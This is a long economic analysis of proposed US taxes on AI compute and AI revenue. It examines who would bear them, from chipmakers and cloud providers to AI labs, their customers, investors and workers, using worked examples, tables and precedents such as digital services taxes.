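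Wyden's staff keep the percentage and calculate a minimum revenue from the data centre's costs. The tax then covers a data centre that a company uses entirely for itself, but it could miss some of the owner's own use of a shared one. In the earlier example, costs plus a 20% margin gave a minimum of $1.08 billion. Suppose the owner now rents 60% of that data centre to a rival lab for $1.1 billion and trains its own models on the rest. The tax applies to the larger of actual revenue and the minimum for the whole data centre, so the owner pays tax on $1.1 billion, and the 40% it uses itself adds nothing to the bill. The staff could avoid this by calculating a separate minimum for internal use and adding it to actual sales.

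A rental tax also gives labs a reason to buy their own chips. Faivre and Cen suggest that companies that only use AI as a tool would be unlikely to develop their own AI to avoid a low tax on AI services, because doing so is expensive. Frontier labs would save more by avoiding a tax on compute. Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in one quarter, and a 3% tax on a bill that size would come to almost $300 million a quarter, or about $1.2 billion a year. Those savings could help pay for a data centre, although the lab would still have to finance the rest and find the chips.

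A lab or cloud company can also control a data centre without owning it. Wyden's staff give the example of a large company that promises, before construction starts, to rent all of a data centre's servers for many years. They would apply the same minimum when one of the largest companies uses such guarantees or other financing to gain control while avoiding formal ownership.

### Providers that own part of a lab

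Amazon sells compute to Anthropic and also owns part of the company. When a provider in this position raises its price, it reduces the value of its investment. If it holds 15% of the lab and charges it an extra $10, and the lab can't recover the money from customers, the value of the provider's stake falls by $1.50, so the provider gains only $8.50. This gives it slightly less reason to pass on a tax than a provider with no stake.

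The provider's investment in the lab also changes who bears the tax. If the lab bears $6 of a $10 tax and the provider bears $4, the provider's shareholders lose another 90 cents through their stake in the lab. They lose $4.90 in total, even though pass-through in the rental market is still 60%.

A percentage tax is easier to avoid when the cloud provider has a stake in the lab. The provider could charge the lab $60 for compute worth $100 and take the other $40 in new shares. A 10% tax would then raise $6 instead of $10. Wyden's staff list sales to a partly owned company among the arrangements that make revenue hard to calculate. Their minimum would limit how much tax a large provider could avoid this way. If the tax were a fixed amount per chip-hour, lowering the price would not reduce it.

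A cloud provider's customers and suppliers can also own part of it. OpenAI's March 2025 deal with CoreWeave included $350 million of CoreWeave shares for the lab. Nvidia, also a shareholder, has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity until 2032 in a deal valued at $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). If a tax drove some labs away, CoreWeave could sell the empty capacity to Nvidia instead of cutting prices to attract new customers. That would make it easier to pass the tax on to the remaining labs, and Nvidia would bear part of the cost of the lost business.

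## Would AI labs pass it on to their customers?

An AI lab can pay a compute tax directly or through higher rent from its cloud provider. How much of the tax it passes on to customers depends largely on whether the tax covers training or inference. A tax on inference raises the cost of supplying each extra token, which gives the lab a reason to raise its prices. The lab can no longer avoid a tax on a finished training run, so that tax doesn't change the most profitable token price, though it can push prices up later.

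### Why a finished training run doesn't change the token price

A hypothetical lab has one model, which cost $100 million to train. Serving a million tokens costs the lab $2. Customers would use 100 trillion tokens a year if tokens were free, and each dollar added to the price per million would reduce that by 10 trillion. The lab's most profitable price is $6 per million, at which it sells 40 trillion tokens a year and earns $160 million after serving costs.

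The government can raise $35 million from this lab by taxing the finished run, or by charging $1 per million tokens:

| | No tax | Tax on the finished run | Tax on tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.50 |
| Tokens sold | 40 trillion | 40 trillion | 35 trillion |
| Tax revenue | – | $35 million | $35 million |
| Lab's profit after training costs | $60 million | $25 million | $22.5 million |

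If the lab charged $6.50 per million tokens to try to recover the tax on the training run, it would earn $157.5 million above its serving costs, $2.5 million less than at $6. The token tax raises the lab's cost of serving a million tokens from $2 to $3, which makes $6.50 the most profitable price.

Whether a tax on rented compute raises the cost of an extra token depends on the lab's contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of compute deals, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. If Anthropic owes tax on that capacity even when it goes unused, the tax doesn't affect the cost of an extra token until the capacity runs out. But Anthropic also used $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. A tax on short-term rentals would raise the cost of extra tokens almost immediately.

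UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* describes three options for a lab that can't get more chips at a reasonable price: limit its users, raise prices or take compute away from training. OpenAI borrowed compute from its research division in March 2025, when the popularity of AI-generated pictures brought in a surge of users. For a lab in this position, serving customers means giving up some research. A tax on inference alone would make serving customers less attractive than research, so the lab might limit their use or charge them more.

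### What labs spend on serving and on research

The newest figures come from Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and an amendment in early November. The $2.4 billion that Kahn gives as the cost of serving customers in the first half of the year was about 15% of revenue. Epoch AI estimated the split for Anthropic in 2025 from press reports, and for two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the labs published before selling shares.

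| Lab and period | Revenue | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Inference as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | About $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 64% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 72% |
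| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 33% |

Two of these rows are rough estimates. The $6.5 billion for Anthropic covers all its compute spending except serving paying customers, so it may include some free use. The OpenAI row combines revenue from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* with compute figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 level, and splits the 2025 total about evenly between research and inference. The older estimate for Anthropic implies $6.8 billion of compute in 2025, fairly close to the figure of about $7.4 billion implied by the company's own numbers.

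Anthropic's inference costs have fallen very quickly relative to its revenue. The first-half figures leave a margin of about 85% after serving costs, which matches the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. DeLong cites a lower estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which has the margin on inference rising from about 38% to more than 70% within a year.

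A 10% tax on inference compute would have come to 6% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 but only 1.5%, or $1.50 per $100 of sales, in the first half of 2026. In response to the $1.50 tax, a monopolist facing straight-line demand would raise its price by 75 cents, and labs in close competition would raise theirs by closer to the full $1.50. Under the constant-elasticity rule from earlier, in which the seller keeps its percentage markup, the price would rise by $10, which is hard to believe while customers can switch to a rival.

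A tax on operations would raise input prices by a larger percentage than output prices, because input and output tokens take about the same arithmetic but labs charge five or six times as much for output. They charge more because output ties up the chip for longer. A model can read a whole prompt in one parallel pass, but it writes its answer one token at a time, as PitchBook (2026) explains, and each new token requires reading the entire model from memory. If the tax came to 10 cents per million tokens, it would add 5% to Sonnet 5.5's input price of $2 and 1% to its output price of $10. A tax on chip-hours would raise the two prices by more similar percentages.

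### How a training tax reaches prices later

A lab that hasn't started its next training run can avoid the tax by not starting. Keep the demand from the earlier example, but suppose several equal labs compete and each has to spend $38 million to train a model. With three labs, the price is $4 and each earns $40 million above its serving costs, enough to pay for training. A fourth lab would reduce each lab's earnings to about $26 million, which wouldn't cover training, so no fourth lab enters.

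| | No tax | 5% tax on training | 10% tax on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model | $38.0 million | $39.9 million | $41.8 million |
| Labs that stay | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Price per million tokens | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.67 |
| Tax revenue | – | $5.7 million | $7.6 million |

The 5% tax has no effect on customers. The 10% tax drives out one lab, and customers pay about $36 million more for the tokens they still buy, nearly five times what the government collects. Most of the difference goes to the two remaining labs. Real labs don't leave so readily, since investors may fund a losing one for years, but they do have other uses for their chips. SpaceX, which owns the smallest of the five frontier labs that Epoch AI tracks, already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and a tax on training would make renting more attractive.

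Labs could also replace their models less often. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). If each new model did the same job for 20% less, a one-month delay would leave customers paying 25% more for that month, even though no list price had changed. Because models are replaced so quickly, a lab that has already sunk money into one training run must decide within months whether the next is worth its price. A training tax could therefore affect customers much sooner than a tax on building railways, for example.

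A lab has to earn enough margin on the tokens it sells to pay for its next model. A 10% tax on all of Anthropic's research and training compute would have cost it about $650 million in the first half of 2026. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some other items, would have fallen from 10% to 6%. A 4% price rise would have restored its profit if customers had bought as much as before.

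The amount would be far smaller if the tax covered only the final run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. If Anthropic's share was the same as OpenAI's, a 10% tax on its final runs would have cost it about $65 million, or 0.4% of revenue. If the tax were charged per operation, final runs would bear a larger share of it than their share of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

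### What holds prices down

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its cloud contracts. Sacra reports that companies often use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new versions appear. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong rival from OpenAI. Price cuts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

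This competition would stop a lab from passing on a tax that only it owed, but it would do much less to stop the labs from passing on a tax they all owed, just as cloud providers can raise rents together. But the labs would owe different amounts. Google would escape a tax on rented compute, so it could hold its prices down while Anthropic and OpenAI paid more.

Open-weight models limit prices in a different way. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American companies such as Fireworks sell access to it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built one of its own models on an earlier version of Kimi. An American tax on inference would apply to Fireworks too, so it would raise the price of Kimi along with Claude's. An American tax on training wouldn't raise Kimi's price, because Moonshot trains its models outside the United States. If American labs tried to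 recover a training tax through higher margins, some of their customers could switch to a model whose developer didn't owe the tax. Customers are most likely to switch for routine work, where the best model isn't worth paying extra for.

Subscriptions make pass-through harder to see. They brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, at fixed prices such as $20, $100 or $200 a month. Suppose a subscriber paying $20 uses $8 of inference compute a month and a 10% tax adds 80 cents. The lab could leave the price at $20 and cut the subscriber's allowance by 9%, which brings its cost back to $8. A subscriber who used the whole allowance would then pay 10% more per token, but a researcher comparing price lists would find no pass-through. Free users pay nothing, so a lab could instead give them less, or show them more advertising, as OpenAI has begun to do.

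A lab that loses money overall can still make a profit on each token, because its losses may come from heavy spending on research. Such a lab has the same reason as any other to pass on a tax on inference. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13.1 billion. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and most of its 2025 compute went into training and research.

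A lab that charges less than the cost of each extra token loses money to win customers, and a tax would add to that loss unless the lab raised its prices. A lab with plenty of cash may still keep its prices low if it expects customers to stay for years. It would then absorb the tax at first and might recover it later. Anthropic, for example, had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns, and it could legally charge less than the most profitable price.

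### The surcharges that followed digital services taxes

The closest precedent is the digital services tax, which several countries have introduced since 2019. It takes a percentage of the revenue large technology companies earn from local users of services such as online advertising, marketplaces and app stores. Like the 3% tax on AI revenue in Representative Casar's bill, it grows with every sale.

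Google responded by adding a surcharge to advertisers' invoices, starting in November 2020 in Britain, Austria and Turkey and in May 2021 in France and Spain.

| Country | Tax rate when the surcharge began | Google's surcharge | Surcharge as a share of the tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Austria | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| France | 3% | 2% | 67% |
| Spain | 3% | 2% | 67% |
| Turkey | 7.5% | 5% | 67% |

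Amazon raised the fees it charges independent sellers by 3% in France in 2019 and by 2% in Britain in 2020, matching each country's tax rate. For a British seller paying a 15% commission on a £100 sale, the fee rose from £15 to £15.30. In 2020, Apple kept its App Store prices in Britain, France and Italy unchanged and reduced what it paid app developers instead.

These are large responses for companies with low unit costs. Supplying an extra ad click costs Google very little, so under the earlier monopoly model a percentage tax should barely raise its prices.

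One possible explanation is that a surcharge doesn't always raise the total that customers pay. Google sells most of its advertising by auction. An advertiser willing to pay £1.02 for a click can bid £1.00 once Google adds 2%, and pay the same total as before. If every advertiser did this, Google would bear the whole tax, even though the surcharge appeared on every invoice. Amazon's sellers can't bid down a published fee, so they did pay more. They then had to decide whether to charge shoppers more while competing with goods that Amazon sells itself, sales the British tax doesn't cover.

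In a much-quoted study published in March 2019, before the French tax became law, the Deloitte law firm Taj forecast that consumers would bear 55% of the burden, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large technology companies about 5%. A technology industry association sponsored the study and had an interest in showing that the tax would not fall on the companies it targeted.

Labs publish their token prices, just as Amazon publishes its fees, so an AI surcharge would probably work more like Amazon's than Google's. For a lab with serving costs of 15% of revenue, the straight-line monopoly model predicts that a 3% revenue tax would raise prices by only about 0.2%, whereas full pass-through would raise them by 3.1%. The behaviour of Google and Amazon suggests that customers' bills would initially rise by closer to 3.1%, at least when the tax covers all the main competitors. Their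 behaviour doesn't show how much of a tax on finished training runs labs would pass on, because that tax doesn't grow when a lab sells more.

### Business customers and the tax on a tax

Most of the money that labs would try to recover would come from other companies, which have customers of their own. About 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September.

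In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, economist Brian Albrecht warns that a compute tax would grow as it moved through these firms, which economists call cascading. He compares it to a 10% tariff on imported car parts, which he says becomes a 30% effective tax on the finished car.

Simple cost shares don't support a 30% price increase. If taxed parts make up half the cost of a car, a 10% tariff raises the cost by 5%, and the price also rises by 5% if the maker keeps its usual percentage markup. A car made entirely of taxed parts would cost 10% more. The price would rise by 30% only if the government taxed the same parts about three times, perhaps as they crossed a border repeatedly, or if companies raised their percentage markups a great deal.

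The 30% is correct as a share of the assembler's own contribution to the car's price. If parts account for 75% of the price, the tariff equals 7.5% of the price. The assembler contributes the other 25%, and 7.5% is 30% of that. This share matters to an assembler competing with foreign rivals that don't pay the tariff, but the buyer's bill doesn't rise by 30%.

The same test can be applied to a 10% tax on AI servers at each step of the supply chain. The example below assumes that each company passes on its cost increase dollar for dollar. It also assumes that servers account for half the cost of rented compute, as in the earlier data-centre example, and that the lab spends 58% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. The last company in the chain is a hypothetical business that spends 5% of its revenue on AI.

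| Stage | Taxed input as a share of the price | Price increase |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | – | 10% |
| Rented compute | 50% | 5% |
| AI service | 58% | 2.9% |
| Business customer's product | 5% | 0.15% |

The tax raises prices by a smaller percentage at each stage because each company adds untaxed costs. The dollar increase can still grow if companies apply a markup to the tax, as they did with the wine tariff.

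Cascading is worse when governments tax several stages. Suppose the data centre, the lab and a software company that resells the lab's model each owe 3% of revenue and pass it on in full. Compute is again 58% of the lab's revenue, and the model is 60% of the software company's. The final price rises by about 6%, double the tax rate. A single company that did all three jobs and owed the tax only on its final sales would need to raise its price by 3.1%. The tax therefore favours companies that do everything in-house, which in AI would help Google more than a start-up.

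### Should businesses be exempt?

Albrecht's deeper objection to taxing compute doesn't depend on the 30% figure. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what consumers buy rather than the goods companies use to make other goods, so that companies can produce as cheaply as possible. Economists call this result production efficiency, and the Cato Institute has also used it to argue against AI taxes.

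Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $90 of compute or $100 of clerks' time. Without a tax, it uses compute. A 20% compute tax raises the cost of using compute to $108, so the insurer switches to clerks. The batch now takes $100 of resources instead of $90, and the government collects nothing. A tax on insurance policies would have raised money without giving the insurer a reason to choose the more expensive method. Albrecht lists drug discovery, weather forecasting and medical imaging among the work that a compute tax would make more expensive.

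In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood apply the same principle to AI taxes. They treat a compute tax as a tax on capital, which discourages investment, and consider it a secondary option while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They would exempt business use from token taxes.

Value-added tax already works roughly this way. A lab would add $10 to a $100 bill, and a business customer could claim the $10 back from the government, but a household couldn't. Tax therefore wouldn't build up as businesses sell to one another. The exemption would also remove most of the tax base, since at least 74% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers too large to be households. Albrecht says the remaining tax would be an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI and shouldn't be called a compute tax.

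These arguments are about the best way to raise money. Korinek and Lockwood state in their first footnote that they don't analyse taxes meant to change behaviour, including taxes that would make developers pay for social harms or existential risks. Companies also use coal to make other goods, but many economists support taxing it because burning it harms people who have no say in the sale. If the largest training runs endanger outsiders, the same reasoning could justify taxing them. Someone like Simon Johnson, who wants to slow automation, would also count the insurer's switch to clerks as a success.

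Korinek and Lockwood discuss one such case later in the paper. They cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz finding that when redistribution is costly, a government may do better to give up some production efficiency and discourage technology that replaces workers. They say similar reasoning applies to compute and token taxes. That reasoning no longer holds once AI has made most labour nearly worthless, because there is then little to gain from steering technology towards helping workers.

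Albrecht accepts that a compute tax might suit someone who simply wants less AI, but doubts that the harm is established. He points out that compute may also benefit outsiders, as when one company's experience makes chips cheaper for everyone, which would be a reason to subsidise it. He is sceptical of that argument too, because people can claim outside benefits or harms for almost anything.

Whoever is right about the harm, a tax meant to correct it couldn't include Korinek and Lockwood's business exemption. Employers replacing staff with AI and labs training their next models would both be exempt as business users, while a student asking Claude for help with an essay would pay the tax.

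## How much would fall on investors and workers?

When a company can't pass a tax on to its customers or suppliers, its profit falls, and its owners usually bear the loss first. They can lose money before the company pays any tax, because share prices depend on expected profits. Over several years, workers can also bear some of the loss if companies respond by investing less.

### How a tax lowers the value of a company

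Investors who want a return of 10% a year will pay $1,000 for a company they expect to earn $100 a year indefinitely. Suppose the government then announces a permanent tax of $20 a year, and the company can recover only $10 of this from its customers. Its profit drops to $90 a year, so investors will now pay only $900, a fall in price that economists call capitalisation.

Whoever owns the company on the day of the announcement loses $100. Someone who buys it the next day pays $900 and earns $90 a year, the same 10% return as before. The new owner does not bear the tax, even though the company still pays it. If a later government repealed the tax, the new owner would gain $100 and the old owner would get nothing back.

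The size of the loss depends on how long investors expect the company to absorb the tax and how sure they are that the tax will become law.

| What investors expect | Fall in the company's value |
|---|---|
| The company absorbs $10 a year permanently | $100 |
| It absorbs $10 a year for two years, and then the tax expires | $17 |
| It absorbs the full $20 for one year, and then passes it all on | $18 |
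| There is a 30% chance that it will absorb $10 a year permanently | $30 |

Shareholders lose little if a chipmaker absorbs a tax only until its next price increase. Those shareholders are mostly well off. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about inequality after AI has automated all work.

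### Rents and the normal return

A tax can lower a company's value without changing what it builds. Korinek and Lockwood define the normal return as the risk-adjusted return investors need before they will make a particular investment. Any income above that is rent. Investors will still make the investment if the tax takes only rent, but not if it cuts into the normal return.

Most compute taxes don't distinguish between the return investors require and rents, the profit above that return. Suppose investors still want 10%, and two projects each cost $100 today and pay out once, a year from now. A revenue tax takes 5% of the payout. A 25% cash-flow tax, which Korinek and Lockwood describe as a way to isolate rents, lets the company deduct the full cost of the investment immediately but not the interest on its loans. In effect, the government pays a quarter of the cost and takes a quarter of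 the proceeds.

| | Ordinary project | Exceptional project |
|---|---|---|
| Payout after a year | $110 | $150 |
| Return without tax | 10% | 50% |
| Return with the revenue tax | 4.5% | 42.5% |
| Return with the cash-flow tax | 10% | 50% |

The revenue tax stops the ordinary project. Both projects go ahead under the cash-flow tax, and the government's $25 share of the exceptional project grows to $37.50.

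Senator Wyden's plan would move federal taxes away from this model by ending bonus depreciation for data centres. That immediate deduction keeps a profits tax off the normal return. He published draft legislation on October 23, 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

Rent is also hard to recognise once an investment has been made. In the earlier example of fixed capacity, $70 of the $100 price of a block of chip time was rent to a provider that already owned its chips. But a provider that hasn't yet bought any needs that $70 to pay for them and for the building. Korinek and Lockwood call such income a quasi-rent. If investors expect the government to tax it away, they won't buy new chips.

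Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose a new lab needs $100 and has a one-in-five chance of being worth $550 in a year, but will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is $110, an ordinary 10% return. If it succeeds, its backers will have made five and a half times their money, which looks like pure rent. But if they had expected a tax to take a tenth of the $550, the expected value would have been $99, and they would not have invested. To avoid deterring them, the government would have to share losses as fully as gains, which Korinek and Lockwood consider difficult in practice.

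### Who in the AI industry earns rents?

Nvidia is the company most likely to be earning monopoly rents, because its margins are very wide. Some of its profit rewards research that might have failed, and some will disappear when the chip shortage ends, but the company probably doesn't need all of it to stay in business. Korinek and Lockwood say that taxing the monopoly rents of companies that produce compute would raise money efficiently.

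A chip tax is a clumsy way to do so, because it applies to every sale regardless of profit. The monopolist in the earlier example earned large rents but still cut its sales when the government taxed each unit. A tax on its profit alone would not have caused that cut.

Cloud providers are harder to classify. The model data centre that Michel uses costs $1 billion and earns an annual profit before tax of only 3.3% of that. Unless loans paid for much of it, investors could do about as well with far safer assets, so there is little or no economic rent for a tax to take. With a 3% revenue tax, nobody would build another such data centre until prices rose. But a provider with chips to lease out during a shortage can earn much more, at least for a while.

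A loss-making lab has no current profit for a tax to reduce. Investors value it for the profits they hope it will make later, and a lasting tax lowers the profits they can expect. Existing shareholders, including employees paid partly in shares, therefore lose immediately. The lab also has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. Whether the hoped-for profits count as rent depends on the odds investors faced when they put money in, which outsiders can't observe.

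Governments may have to tax rents and normal returns at the same rate because they can't tell the two apart. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, if limits on consumption taxes already justify some tax on capital, rents justify a higher one. Each increase in the rate still discourages some investment, but it also raises revenue from rents, which would exist anyway.

### When a revenue tax is larger than the profit

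Michel's main objection to the Wyden plan is that a tax on revenue ignores whether a company can afford it. If prices stay the same, the share of profit that the tax takes is simply the tax rate divided by the profit margin:

| Profit margin | Share of profit taken by a 3% revenue tax |
|---|---|
| 67%, Nvidia's operating margin in October 2026 | 4.5% |
| 15%, Michel's model data centre | 20% |
| 10% | 30% |
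| 2%, typical of a grocery shop | 150% |

If a company has revenue of $100 and costs of $98, the tax takes $3 and turns its $2 profit into a $1 loss. Data centres also pay property and electricity taxes that don't shrink when profits do. Michel calculates that with a 10% margin, the model data centre's total taxes would exceed its profit in four of the 12 places he examined.

The 150% figure is calculated correctly, but it can't last because companies don't operate at a loss indefinitely. If all the company's competitors owe the same tax and have similarly thin margins, they must all raise prices or leave the market. A price increase of just over 1% would end the loss, and about 3.1% would restore the $2 profit, as it would for Michel's data centre. Thin margins are therefore a reason to expect companies to pass nearly all of the tax on to customers once contracts allow it.

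A company would raise its prices less if its rivals owed less tax or had wider margins. A large cloud provider could hold its price down for a year or two and gain customers as smaller operators closed. The largest companies would probably pay the most in dollars, as Wyden's staff expect, but Michel points out that the tax would take a larger share of profit from less profitable operators.

### Could workers end up paying?

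Opponents of taxes on AI often argue that workers would bear them. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, says that owners shift taxes on capital to workers by investing less, which slows productivity growth and eventually lowers wages.

Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) explains how a tax on income from capital lowers wages. Savers want a certain return after tax, perhaps 3% to 5% a year, and if they can't get it they spend their money instead. The tax therefore reduces investment until machines are scarce enough to earn savers their old return after tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so they produce less and earn less.

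A standard textbook economy shows how large the effect can be. Suppose output is $100, a third of it goes to the owners of capital, savers require a 5% return after tax, and machines never wear out. With a 20% tax on capital income, machines must earn 6.25% before tax. The stock of machines eventually shrinks by about 28%, and wages fall by about 11%, from $66.70 to $59.60. Workers lose about $7 while the government collects only $6, so even giving them all the revenue wouldn't fully compensate them.

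This result assumes that savers will not accept a return below 5%, however little capital there is. Albrecht acknowledges that the supply of capital would respond less if each extra machine cost more to build than the last. That describes AI chips in late 2026 well. As long as factories can't meet demand, a tax is more likely to reduce the income of chipmakers and their suppliers than to reduce the number of chips.

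The shortage may protect workers for only a few years. Albrecht considers it plausible that the most advanced AI hardware loses 30% of its value every year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. At that rate, if owners stopped buying hardware, their stock would lose about half its value in two years. By contrast, a tax on buildings could take decades to reduce their number.

The example also taxes every machine in the economy. If the tax fell only on compute, savers would put some of their money into other equipment that also makes workers more productive, so wages would fall less. Some workers, such as the insurance clerks in the earlier example, would gain.

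The evidence that extra capital raises wages is much stronger than the evidence on how much. Michel cites a review suggesting that 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%, but in the standard textbook model the figure is about a third of 1%. If a country's capital is worth three times its annual output, the 3% figure implies that $3 of extra capital would raise total wages by $2 every year, which is hard to believe.

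Trammell and Patel accept that this reasoning has held in the past. As owners accumulated capital, it became less valuable and labour became more valuable, just as a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital has not easily substituted for labour, at least in the United States.

Trammell and Patel expect this to change when robots and computers can do every job. Production would then no longer depend on workers, so extra machines would not raise wages, and a tax on machines couldn't reduce wages by leaving workers short of tools. Almost all income would go to the owners of capital, and Trammell and Patel argue that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality. They mean capital in general, and don't specifically propose a tax on compute.

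Trammell and Patel also concede that a tax on capital would permanently slow growth in a fully automated economy if it discouraged saving, because growth there comes from building more machines. Owners could also move new investment abroad more easily, because a robot factory doesn't need local workers. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes on capital. Albrecht replies that coordination would stop capital from moving but couldn't make people save, so some machines would never get built.

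The two sides are largely describing different economies. Albrecht's argument applies as long as production needs both workers and machines, which he expects to continue through a long transition even if full automation eventually arrives. Michel points out that labour's share of American net income is still close to its long-run average of 69%. A tax introduced in the next few years would therefore mostly operate under the conditions Albrecht describes, but his strongest result also requires the supply of capital to respond far more freely than chip supply does now.

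### What share prices have shown so far

In principle, investors' losses should be the easiest part of the burden to measure. Economists can use event studies, which compare how a share price moved after news with how it would probably have moved otherwise, based on the rest of the market. There seems to be no formal event study of a tax on AI compute. The closest available evidence comes from a threat.

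On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that American companies building data centres abroad would face a "tremendous tax". He gave no rate or start date, and admitted that he hadn't yet told his own officials, as Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Threatens a “Tremendous Tax” on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas*, lists how five exposed companies' shares moved that day:

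| Company | Change in share price |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | −2.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.8% |
| Amazon | −4.1% |
| Equinix | −4.9% |
| Digital Realty | −6.6% |

The ranking looks plausible, since Equinix and Digital Realty rent out data-centre space around the world and depend on that business more than the others do. But technology shares were falling generally that day, and Ehsan says it is unclear how much Trump's remarks contributed. If comparable shares fell by 3%, for example, the threat would account for about one percentage point of Amazon's fall and none of Alphabet's.

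The size of Alphabet's loss is another reason for doubt. A 2.7% fall in the value of a company worth $3.35 trillion is roughly $90 billion. Trump had singled out Google's planned investment of at least $15 billion in Finland, but even a tax equal to the full $15 billion would explain only about a sixth of the loss. Investors might have feared a much wider tax, but Trump didn't say whether existing sites would be exempt. If existing sites were exempt, their owners might even gain from facing less new competition.

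A researcher could improve on the daily figures by comparing share prices in the minutes before and after Trump spoke, or by comparing data-centre landlords that operate abroad with those that don't. Even then, a real tax proposal would often have too little chance of passing to move share prices noticeably. If Nvidia permanently absorbed a 5% revenue tax, its operating profit would fall by about 7.5%. News that raised the chance of such a tax from zero to 10% should therefore lower its share price by about 0.75%, which is hard to detect when the price often moves by 2% in a day.

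The levies on Nvidia's sales to China would be no easier to study, because the government granted export licences in return. Nvidia's shares could have risen on news of the levy if investors thought the licences were worth more than the levy cost. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares to follow.

Even a clear change in share prices would measure only the loss to shareholders. The monopolist that passed on half of a tax lost more than the government collected, so an economist who looked only at the fall in its share price might wrongly conclude that customers had paid none of the tax. Share prices also can't measure the effect on wages, which would change over years as companies decided what to build.

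## Does passing the tax on weaken its effect on training?

A supplier has to pass a compute tax on to a lab before the lab can pass it on to its customers, and these two steps have opposite effects on training. The higher price for compute gives the lab a reason to train less, but if the lab then raises its token prices, the extra revenue lets it keep training. People who object that the tax will "just get passed on" are usually thinking of the second step.

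### From suppliers to labs

If Nvidia and the cloud providers absorb a chip tax, a lab planning its next run pays the same price per chip-hour as before and has no reason to change its plan. Whichever company owes the tax, the tax directly discourages training only to the extent that it raises what labs pay for compute, tax included.

Even if the tax is passed on to labs in full, their training runs won't necessarily be smaller, because labs compete with other buyers for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half.

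The earlier chipmaker can make 850 chips a month and has orders for 1,000 at $100 each. Suppose labs ordered 400 of those chips and would cancel one for every $1 increase in price, while other buyers ordered 600 and would cancel nine. The chipmaker fills the same share of every order.

| | No tax | $10 tax, fully passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $100 | $110 |
| Labs' orders | 400 | 390 |
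| Other buyers' orders | 600 | 510 |
| Share of each order filled | 85% | 94% |
| Chips delivered to labs | 340 | 368 |
| Chips delivered to others | 510 | 482 |

The labs pay the whole tax on their chips and still end up with more of them, because the tax drives other buyers out of the queue. If the labs had been more price-sensitive than the other buyers, they would have ended up with fewer. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* lists letting the most valuable uses continue as an advantage of taxes, except in a world where the buyers willing to pay most also pose the most risk. Someone worried about the largest training runs may think we live in that world.

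### From labs to customers

A lab can recover the tax from its customers only to the extent that they keep buying at the higher price. Suppose a lab sells $10 billion of tokens a year, owes $500 million in tax and raises its prices by 5%. If customers buy as much as before, the lab recovers the full tax. If they buy 5% fewer tokens, revenue falls to $9.975 billion, and the lab recovers only what it saves by serving fewer tokens.

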